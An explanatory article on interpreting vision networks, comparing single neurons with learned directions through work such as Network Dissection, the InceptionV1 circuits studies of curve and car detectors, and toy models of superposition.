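# Feature dictionaries and single neurons as ways to interpret vision networks

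## Neurons, directions and features in a vision network

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and computes an output, such as the label "sports car" or a list of numbers that other software can use to compare and sort images. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so it can become very accurate without anyone knowing how it gets its answers. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training, usually by picking a quantity inside the network and finding what in an image makes it rise or fall. They disagree about which quantities to pick. Some study single neurons, while others study directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and learn large dictionaries of them from data.

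### A car photograph in two kinds of network

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* and entered in an image-recognition contest under the name GoogLeNet. A colour photograph of a car enters the network as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers at each pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each a window of weights 7 pixels by 7. At each place in the photograph, the network multiplies the values under the window by the weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The window moves two pixels at a time, so each filter produces a grid of 112 × 112 results, called a channel. Because the weights stay the same everywhere, a filter that responds to vertical edges responds to them anywhere in the picture.

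Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. Most of them run windows of several sizes side by side and join the results. Between some layers a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. Szegedy and colleagues give these sizes:

| Stage | Grid of positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
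| Layer 3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| Layer 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| Layer 4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| Layer 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |
| Average over positions | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Class scores | none | 1,000 |

In later layers, the grid is coarser and the list of numbers at each position is longer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay based on close study of InceptionV1, reports edge and curve detectors in early layers and detectors for wheels and floppy ears in later ones. It also describes a car neuron in layer 4c that responds to car windows at the top of the image region it covers and wheels at the bottom. At the end, the network averages the last grid across positions to get 1,024 numbers, computes a weighted sum of them for each of the 1,000 classes, and converts the sums into probabilities.

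A vision transformer, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), instead cuts the same photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version (ViT-Base), and adds another vector to each one to encode the patch's place in the picture. It also puts one extra vector in front, the class token, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image.

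These 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the first step, attention, several attention heads work in parallel. For each vector, a head computes weights over all 197 vectors, which add up to one, and mixes information from the vectors in those proportions. Even in the first layer, a patch that shows a wheel can therefore affect a distant patch that shows the roof. The second step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), treats each vector separately. It expands the vector's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each and compresses the result back to 768.

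Neither step overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its result to what is already there, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. For the class token, leaving aside some rescaling, this gives

final vector = starting vector + sum over all layers of (attention output + MLP output).

The network computes its answer from this final vector alone, so any information it uses about the car must reach the class token through attention. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) describes two separate functions within an attention head. The attention weights, which differ from image to image, control which patches contribute, while a matrix that is the same for all images controls what information moves from those patches to the class token, such as redness.

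Three other networks appear often in this literature. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers, in which each block adds its result to a running total. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Its training moves the vector for an image towards the vector for its caption and away from those for other captions. To classify a photograph with CLIP, one encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023, *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*). CLIP's image network can be a vision transformer or a ResNet. DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023, *DINOv2*) is a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels. The largest has about a billion weights, and the smaller ones were trained to imitate it.

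### Neurons, activation vectors, directions and features

At layer 4e of InceptionV1, the car photograph is represented by 832 numbers at each of 14 × 14 = 196 positions. The 832 numbers at one position form an activation vector, and each entry is the activation of one neuron. A neuron in a convolutional network is thus a whole channel, which the network computes at all 196 positions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article on ways of inspecting units, instead reserves the word "neuron" for a channel at a single position. In a vision transformer, the neurons could be either the 768 coordinates of the residual stream or the 3,072 values in the middle of each MLP.

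A direction is a list of weights, one for each neuron in a layer. To read a direction on an image, multiply each neuron's activation by its weight and add up the products. This is the dot product, which Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, write as f_u(x) = f(x)·u, where f(x) is the activation vector for image x and u is the direction. They illustrate it with a layer of only two neurons, in which neuron 1 fires for cars and for cats. With invented numbers, and a car direction that gives neuron 1 a weight of 0.8 and neuron 2 a weight of 0.6:

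| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Car direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 3 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0 |
| Cat | 4 | 0 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.2 |
| Horse | 0 | 4 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

Neither neuron singles out the car, because neuron 1 gives the cat the same value and neuron 2 gives the horse a higher one. The direction ranks the car first. A neuron is itself a direction, with one weight of 1 and all the others 0. For example, the weights (1, 0) return neuron 1's activation unchanged. The direction still gives readings of 3.2 and 2.4 for the animals because three things are represented in two neurons, which researchers call superposition.

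A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, such as a curve, a wheel or a dog's head. Authors define the word differently. Olah and colleagues call any numerical function of the input a feature, and speculate that the meaningful ones correspond to directions. Klindt and colleagues define a feature by whether people can recognise what a set of images has in common. It helps to distinguish the property from a direction, because any list of 832 numbers defines a direction in layer 4e, and most of these directions may not match anything a person could name.

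### How researchers find out what a unit does

The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate a neuron or direction, and look at the top ones. These top-activating images are real pictures of the kind the network was built for. But they show what accompanies a high activation, which may not be what causes it. If the top images for a neuron all show cars on asphalt, the neuron might be responding to the asphalt rather than the cars.

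Feature visualisation constructs an image to find what causes a unit to activate. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that strongly activates the unit, so researchers constrain it, for instance by shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps. The resulting image can still mislead. For one neuron in layer 4a, *Feature Visualization* shows an optimised image with eyes and downward curves that looks like the top of a dog's head. Further images, optimised to differ from one another, suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture instead. The photographs that activated it most supported this, including one of a spoon with roughly the right colour and texture.

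A more serious problem is that an optimised image may activate a unit through different patterns of activity in earlier layers than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on the class units in InceptionV1's last layer, whose functions are known. They compared the activations that optimised images and photographs produced in every earlier layer. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for optimised images and photographs of the same class were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of different classes. The team also altered a network so that its optimised images showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. They advise using optimised images together with real ones to form ideas about a unit, but not to confirm those ideas.

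Both methods examine what drives a unit, while ablation and steering test how the unit affects the output. Ablation sets the unit to zero or to its average over many images, and steering sets it to some other chosen value. Gandelsman and colleagues removed attention heads in CLIP that tracked a misleading cue in a set of bird photographs, and accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 48% to 73%, which is good evidence that those heads had been reducing accuracy. However, an ablation measures only the effect of the paths it cuts. In a larger CLIP model, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the MLPs' direct contributions to the final vector with their averages, and accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from 75.25% to 74.12%. This small drop doesn't show that the MLPs hardly matter, because the attention layers above them still received the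 MLPs' normal output.

### Polysemantic neurons and the choice of unit

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for something the three might share and concluded that there was nothing, because images optimised to activate the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny bodywork. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites two other groups who also found vision neurons that fire on unrelated concepts.

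A neuron that responds to varied images is not necessarily polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron in layer 5a that responds to many kinds of ball, which look quite different but obviously belong together. Deciding which images are related takes judgment, and some cases will be borderline.

Neuron 55 makes it harder to explain how the network recognises a car, because a high activation could mean a car or a cat. This ambiguity multiplies from layer to layer. As Olah and colleagues point out, a connection between two neurons with five meanings each is really 25 connections. Researchers therefore disagree about which units an explanation of object recognition should use. One option is to keep using neurons despite their ambiguity. Another is to look for better directions, though a layer has infinitely many. *Feature Visualization* (2017) noted that there was almost no understanding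 of how to select them, and the most popular remedy since has been sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a set of directions from activation vectors. Attention heads are another candidate, but CLIP has few heads compared with the concepts it learns, so *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits each head's contribution further, neuron by neuron. Gentile and colleagues instead take directions straight from the weights of each head, without running any images.

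A proposed unit can fall short as an explanation in several ways. People may not be able to tell what it responds to. It may reflect the method used to find it more than the network itself. Even if its meaning is clear, it may not show how the network gets from wheels and windows to the label "car". A full list of the parts present in a photograph might still not explain why the network recognises the whole.

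### "Part of" and "kind of"

The hierarchy of parts and wholes is easy to confuse with the hierarchy of kinds. A terrier is a kind of dog, so a network that has identified a terrier has also identified a dog. A wheel is part of a car, but a network that has identified a wheel has not necessarily identified a car, because the wheel might belong to a wheelbarrow. A car can also be visible without its wheels, for example when it is parked in long grass.

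The two relations also call for different arithmetic. To detect a whole from its parts, a neuron has to combine several pieces of evidence, often in particular places, as the car neuron in layer 4c does with wheels below and windows above. To detect a general kind, a neuron has to respond to any one of several alternatives, as the ball neuron does. InceptionV1's machinery for dog heads uses both sorts of arithmetic. According to Olah and colleagues, it assembles heads from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, keeps left-facing and right-facing heads on separate paths for several layers, and then merges them in neurons that respond to either. (Left-facing and right-facing are poses and not kinds, but the merging works the same way.)

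"Hierarchy" in the literature can mean either how specific kinds fall under general ones or how parts make up a whole. ImageNet's labels make the two easy to confuse because they separate closely related kinds, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. A researcher who finds units for "dog", "husky" and "Eskimo dog" has found a hierarchy of kinds, but still does not know how the network combines a snout and two ears to recognize any of them.

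## The case for studying single neurons

The idea that one neuron can stand for one thing comes from neuroscience. Klindt and colleagues trace it to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal and the physiologist Horace Barlow, who applied it to perception in 1972. According to this view, known as the single neuron doctrine, each sensory neuron encodes a feature that is meaningful by itself. Recordings from animals had already suggested this. In 1953, Barlow described cells in the frog's retina that fire for dots on a contrasting background, and in 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that fire for lines of a particular orientation and width.

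A standard account of object recognition in the brain grew out of recordings from single neurons. In this account, neurons at early stages detect oriented lines, later ones combine the lines into more complex shapes, and single neurons at the highest stages represent whole objects, such as a hand or a friend's face. This account inspired the design of convolutional networks. Neuroscientists have since paid more attention to the joint activity of many neurons, and they too find cells that respond to several unrelated things.

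The resemblance to the brain is a reason to look at a network's neurons, but it doesn't show that they carry features. A more practical reason to study neurons is that they are already part of the network. A researcher who studies neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 doesn't have to train a second model or decide how many units it should have. Anyone with a copy of the network will find the same neuron, and the network's weights connect it to the neurons before and after it. There is also a mathematical argument that neurons differ from other directions.

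### Why the neuron axes are special

One can describe an activation vector along any set of axes. If a network only computed weighted sums, the choice of axes would make no difference, because rotating them in one layer and rotating them back in the next would leave every output the same. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately, replacing negative totals with zero.

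Suppose two neurons have totals of 3 and −1. ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (1.41, −2.83), which ReLU turns into (1.41, 0). Rotating the axes back gives (1, 1) instead of (3, 0), so the network would compute something different. The only changes of axes that avoid this problem are reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number.

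Klindt and colleagues use this to explain why any neurons should be interpretable at all. With K neurons, the possible combinations of positive and negative totals divide the space into 2^K regions. For three neurons there are eight:

| Totals before ReLU | Number of regions | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| All three positive | 1 | Unchanged |
| Two positive | 3 | Two neurons carry what remains |
| One positive | 3 | One neuron carries what remains |
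| None positive | 1 | Zero |

For any image in the third row, a single neuron holds all the information that the layer passes on. Klindt and colleagues therefore predicted that neurons that are active when the others are inactive would be easier to interpret. To test this, they used an automatic measure to score each neuron by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most. As predicted, neurons whose activity rose and fell with that of the others scored lower.

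This is a correlation with a computed score, so it supports the explanation only modestly. The argument also doesn't establish what each axis represents, since photographs of cats and cars could fall into the same region and activate the same neuron. It applies only where a function acts on each coordinate separately. In a vision transformer, that includes the 3,072 values in the middle of each MLP but not the 768 coordinates of the residual stream.

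### Network Dissection

Whether trained networks really do place recognisable properties on their neuron axes is something one can measure. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did so with Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

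1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image, and mark the pixels where the value reaches the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels for each concept, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) across the whole dataset.
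5. If the best score is above 0.04, count the neuron as a detector for that concept.

The score in step 4 is

IoU = pixels both marked and labelled / pixels marked, labelled or both.

Bau and colleagues give each layer an overall score equal to its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts for which it has at least one detector.

Suppose a neuron marks 10,000 pixels, people have labelled 30,000 pixels as car, and 4,000 pixels belong to both sets. The union is 36,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000/36,000, or about 0.11. Scores tend to be low because the neuron marks so few pixels. If cars covered 5% of all pixels and a neuron marked 0.5%, all of them on cars, it would still score only 0.10. But a threshold of 0.04 also accepts weak matches. The first neuron would pass with only about 15% of its marked pixels on cars. Even so, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation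 of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only a small fraction of neurons in a ResNet pass. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold affected the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Human raters also checked the labels from Network Dissection on AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers. In the fifth layer, raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those neurons, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human-written descriptions and 71% of the labels from Network Dissection. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the descriptions but only 37% of the labels, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

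The detectors vary with the network's task. Networks trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise ImageNet's objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. An AlexNet trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. This suggests that neurons learn to represent what the network needs for its task, even though no neuron is explicitly trained to detect a lamp or a wheel.

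### The rotation test

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others reported that single neurons in high layers were no more interpretable than random combinations of them. If that were right, researchers would have no reason besides habit to study single neurons rather than other combinations.

Bau and colleagues tested the claim on the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They rotated its 256 axes at random, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of all 256 neurons, and ran Network Dissection on the new axes as if they were neurons. The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. When they tried smaller rotations, the number declined steadily as the angle grew. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet,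 and both lost detectors.

A rotation destroys no information. If f(x) is the layer's output, Q the rotation and g the rest of the network, then

g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ(Q f(x))),

where Qᵀ turns the axes back. A network that does this before its next layer gives exactly the same answers as before. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the upper layers without telling them how to undo the rotation. Accuracy at naming scenes reached 51.7%, against 51.9% for upper layers retrained on the original axes. The loss of detectors therefore reflects how the information lines up with the neurons, and not how much of it there is.

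Random combinations may have looked so good because a handful of top-activating images can make a direction look more selective than it is. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared the best neuron for a concept with the best rotated axis for it. For heads, the images that activated the rotated axis most looked highly consistent, but the axis had a lower IoU than the neuron over the whole dataset.

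Alignment with neurons also depends on training. Batch normalisation, a common technique, rescales each neuron's activations throughout training. An AlexNet trained with it had far fewer detectors than one trained without it, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily.

The rotation test shows that neurons are better than random directions, at least in AlexNet, but it doesn't compare them with well-chosen directions. In 256 dimensions, a random axis is almost at right angles to any given direction (the cosine of the angle is typically about 1/16). If the network represented cars along a direction that combined several neurons, a random rotation would almost certainly miss it.

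Special axes also don't have to carry one feature each. Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each neuron, so it could count neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars, as a cat detector and leave out its response to cars. Bau and colleagues print examples from layer 4e of a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, including a neuron that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets.

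*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* also objects that a match between a neuron and a concept doesn't show what the neuron does for the network. A neuron's activation could closely track whether an image contains a car, yet have no influence on whether the network outputs the label "car". Testing for that influence requires ablating the neuron or closely examining the weights.

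### Neuron families in InceptionV1

In 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others published Circuits, a series of articles that examined InceptionV1 one neuron at a time. They sorted all 1,056 neurons in its first five convolutional stages into families whose members detect variations on one thing, such as the same curve in different orientations. To understand a neuron, the team looked at images optimised to activate it, the photographs that activated it most, and its weights to the layers before and after.

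| Stage | Neurons | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 | Edges, colour contrasts |
| Second convolution | 64 | Edges, with less regard to exact position or which side is darker |
| Third convolution | 192 | Lines, corners, very small curves |
| Layer 3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| Layer 3b | 480 | Larger curves, boundaries of objects, parting fur, crude small heads |

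The team presented the families as a working classification. Some neurons were the subject of a whole article, while many others got only a few minutes' attention, and the team considered some families to be only convenient groupings. Many neurons in layer 3b have no simple description. Still, the team found things that a fixed list of concepts would miss. For example, one neuron seems to detect whiskers that point left, but its closest match in Network Dissection was "cat".

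Another family of neurons responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. Olah and colleagues hadn't expected such neurons, but the pattern often occurs where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background, and the network uses it to find the edges of objects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the article on this family, notes that these neurons also fire where the level of detail changes within a single object, so they don't detect only object boundaries.

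Olah and colleagues found both this family and the curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 (another convolutional network) and a ResNet. This agreement between networks would be surprising if neurons were an arbitrary way of dividing up a layer. The team called the evidence anecdotal because it covered only a couple of simple features and did not include a systematic comparison.

### Testing the curve detectors

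*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), the most thorough study in the series, examines ten neurons in layer 3b. The researchers chose curves because sceptics might accept them as a modest step beyond edges, and because anyone can draw curves to specification. They set out to show that curves themselves make these neurons fire, that colour, texture and size matter little, that the neurons have no important second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

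The study began with photographs and concentrated on neuron 379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The images came in equal numbers from each part of the neuron's activation range. He put them into four groups: curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and images without a curve. The groups separated clearly by activation, and the strongest activations came from curves.

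Strong activations are rare, though. Neuron 379 is above zero in only 11% of cases, and usually only slightly. The team therefore estimated how much each group of images contributes to the neuron's total activation, and found that curves and imperfect curves account for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, since many of the images that Cammarata had marked as having no curve contained a faint one. This is plausible, but the team found the faint curves by visualising what had activated the neuron, so the check was not independent of the neuron.

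Many of the photographs that activate neuron 379 most strongly show clocks. To test whether the neuron detects clocks, the team multiplied each activation in layer 3a by its weight, since the neuron's value before ReLU is a weighted sum of those activations. The products showed which parts of the photographs raised the sum, and these were the curves.

Drawings allowed finer control, so the team drew curves with many combinations of orientation and radius and plotted the neuron's activation for each one. These plots extend the tuning curve, a standard tool in neuroscience that shows how a neuron's response changes as one property of the image varies. Simple drawings raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The activation fell as the curve turned away from the neuron's preferred orientation, but a wide range of radii activated the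 neuron. Changing the colour or filling in the shape had little effect.

A corner with the right orientation might have activated the neurons just as strongly as a curve. To test this, the team drew corners and rounded them off in steps, and the neurons fired more strongly with each step. In another test, they rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons. As that neuron stopped firing, the one for the next orientation started.

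The weights provide a different kind of evidence. A grid of weights connects each small curve detector in layer 3a to a larger one in 3b. When the two prefer similar orientations, the positive weights trace out the larger curve, so the neuron in 3b adds up short pieces of curve along a longer one. When they prefer opposing orientations, the weights are negative. The team then built curve detectors from scratch, setting the weights by hand according to this explanation. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that these artificial neurons approximate the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. This is the best evidence in the study because it shows that the explanation is complete enough to reproduce most of what the neurons do.

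Cammarata and colleagues also reported that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, and that the ten neurons' tuning curves leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find detectors for missing orientations, so even for the best-studied family, the neurons were not a full list of the network's features.

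The team expected to spend a week on the curve detectors and took months, although they say they had understood the basics at first glance.

### How the car neuron combines parts

The car neuron in layer 4c, which detects windows above wheels, is much closer to an object label than a curve detector is. Olah and colleagues use it to show how a network can assemble a whole from its parts. Its main inputs from the previous layer are neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* summarizes this as "windows + car body + wheels = car".

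The window over which the car neuron computes its sum covers several neighbouring positions, and each input neuron has a separate weight at each of them. A positive weight means that finding the part there raises the car neuron's total, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. With invented weights, and the window reduced to three rows, the arrangement could look like this:

| Row | Car windows | Car body | Wheels |
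|---|---|---|---|
| Top | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Suppose each part neuron has an activation of 1 in the rows where its part appears and 0 elsewhere. The car neuron takes the weighted sum, subtracts a constant (here 3) and applies ReLU:

| Photograph | Windows | Body | Wheels | Sum minus 3 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
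| Car in long grass, wheels hidden | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wheelbarrow | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Car upside down | −1 | 0 + 1 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

A wheel alone isn't enough to activate the neuron, but a car with hidden wheels still activates it weakly. An upside-down car has all the right parts but fails to activate it because they are in the wrong vertical order. The car as a whole can still be anywhere in the photograph, because the network repeats the calculation at every position.

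This is much more informative than saying that the neuron is active when there is a car, because it identifies the parts, where they have to be, and how the network combines them. But the network adds the signals from the parts, so a strong signal from one can make up for the absence of another. In the example, an activation of 2 for windows in the top row, with nothing else active, would give 4 − 3 = 1, the same as the car in long grass.

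Describing the car neuron as a combination of three inputs leaves out the smaller inputs it receives from many of the hundreds of other neurons in the previous layer. Many connections in InceptionV1 also run through an intermediate step with its own ReLU. Olah and colleagues leave this ReLU out of the grids of weights they show for such connections, so the grids are approximations.

Olah and colleagues stress that an account of this kind makes predictions. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to say what will change when they edit its weights. The team tried this elsewhere in the network by removing a neuron that detects a head and neck facing right, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. Their essay describes the car neuron's weights but no such edit to them.

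### Where the car goes next

In layer 4c, a single neuron seems to be the right unit for studying the car feature. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, 4d, the network spreads this feature over several neurons that seem to detect mainly other things, particularly dogs, rather than using the 4c neuron to build a better car neuron.

The network had already separated cars from dogs before it mixed them again in a single neuron, so poor recognition doesn't explain why this polysemantic neuron responds to both. Olah and colleagues think the network mixes them because this saves neurons. They argue that photographs rarely show a dog and a car at once, so later layers can still work out which is present, and the network doesn't need a neuron for cars alone.

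An experiment by Bau and colleagues fits the idea that neurons are in short supply. They widened the fifth layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons and trained the network on scenes. The wider layer had many more unique detectors, and the network's accuracy was almost the same. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, brought no significant increase in detectors. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it recognise scenes. The measurement could also have missed an increase, because it doesn't count detectors for concepts that aren't in Broden's list.

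Explaining the label "car" neuron by neuron becomes difficult at layer 4d, where every neuron that carries the car feature also responds to something else. Olah and colleagues called such polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their approach. They hoped that researchers might "unfold" a network into one whose neurons each have a single meaning, or train networks without polysemantic neurons. For now, researchers have to read several neurons together, as a direction, to find the car feature in layer 4d.

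## The case that features outnumber neurons

The idea that InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs in layer 4d to save neurons is an instance of the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons and many neurons become polysemantic. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argued for it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks on artificial data, where they knew every feature in advance.

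If two features lie along directions at right angles, the presence of one has no effect on the reading of the other. Layer 4e of InceptionV1 has 832 neurons, so at most 832 directions can all be at right angles to each other. But if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network that uses such directions can represent many more features, but with interference: the presence of one feature slightly changes the readings for others. Elhage and colleagues compare such a network to a noisy simulation of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

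### The toy model

The toy model takes a list of n feature values, x, compresses it into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, so h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To rebuild feature i, the model takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a constant bᵢ and applies ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise

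Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

added up over all examples. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, for example, floppy ears would have a high importance.

Elhage and colleagues set each feature to zero with a fixed probability, and otherwise to a random value between 0 and 1. Features that are usually zero are sparse, and features that are usually present are dense. The team expects many visual features to be sparse, because most positions in an image contain no curve, horizontal edge or dog's head. When they trained the model to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers, the result depended on sparsity:

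| How often each feature is zero | Directions in the trained model |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features at right angles, the other three left out |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features in two pairs of opposite directions, the fifth left out |
| 90% of the time | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

Without the ReLU, the model never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

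### Three features in a plane

A case small enough to work out by hand shows why sparsity matters. Give three features, A, B and C, directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. If each feature has a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent, and b is zero, the model gives these readings for A, B and C:

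| Present | h | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The model rebuilds a single feature exactly. When two occur together, each halves the other's reading. When all three occur, their directions cancel and h is the same as for an empty input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no decoder could tell an input with all three features from an empty one.

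Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two occur together with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so the average error is

0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The alternative is to put A and B at right angles and leave C out. The model's best output for C is then a constant, C's average value p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p).

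| p | Error from sharing | Error from leaving C out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.25 |

If features are rare, sharing is much better, because leaving C out causes errors whenever C occurs, while sharing causes them only when features coincide. If each feature is present more than a third of the time, leaving C out is better. A lower importance for C would move this crossover to a smaller p. (The table compares only two fixed arrangements, and training might find a better one.)

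The ReLU is essential here. Without it, a single active feature would produce false readings of −0.5 for the other two, for a total squared error of 0.5. For rare features, the expected squared error would then be about 1.5p with sharing, compared with about p if C were left out.

This calculation depends on how often features occur together, which is different from whether they are correlated. Two independent features that are each present half the time are uncorrelated but occur together in a quarter of all cases. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) draws the same distinction for sparse autoencoders and attributes polysemanticity in their learned features to co-occurrence.

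### Parts that occur together

The parts of an object tend to appear together. If A, B and C were wheels, car windows and bodywork, a photograph of a car would contain all three, and the model would reconstruct none of them. If networks shared directions this way, they would be worst at recognising the combinations that make up objects.

Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained the toy model on bundles of features that always occur together. They suggest fur, ears and eyes as an example of such a bundle for animals, and corners, windows and doors for buildings. With two bundles of two features and a two-dimensional h, the model put features from the same bundle at right angles. In a separate experiment with features that never occur together, it put them in opposite directions. A combination of the two patterns might look like this:

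wheel = (1, 0), car window = (0, 1), snout = (−1, 0), fur = (0, −1)

A car gives h = (1, 1), so wheel and car window both read 1, while snout and fur read −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A dog is also recovered exactly. The arrangement fails for a photograph of a dog leaning out of a car, because all four directions cancel out. The parts of an object can therefore occur together without interfering, provided each shares its direction with parts of something that rarely appears beside that object. InceptionV1 mixes cars with dogs in layer 4d, which fits this pattern.

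In a convolutional network, features interfere only when they occur at the same position in the image. A position in an early layer covers a small piece of the image, which will seldom contain both a wheel and a window. Positions in later layers cover more, and InceptionV1's final pooling layer averages over the whole image. Interference should therefore be a greater problem in later layers than in early ones.

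The number of features present at once also affects how many neurons a network needs. Shi and colleagues report a theoretical result for networks that read every feature with a fixed weighted sum. To guarantee small errors for every possible combination of features, these networks need a number of neurons that grows roughly with the square of the number of features present at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A network may need fewer neurons for typical photographs than this guarantee implies, since most combinations never occur.

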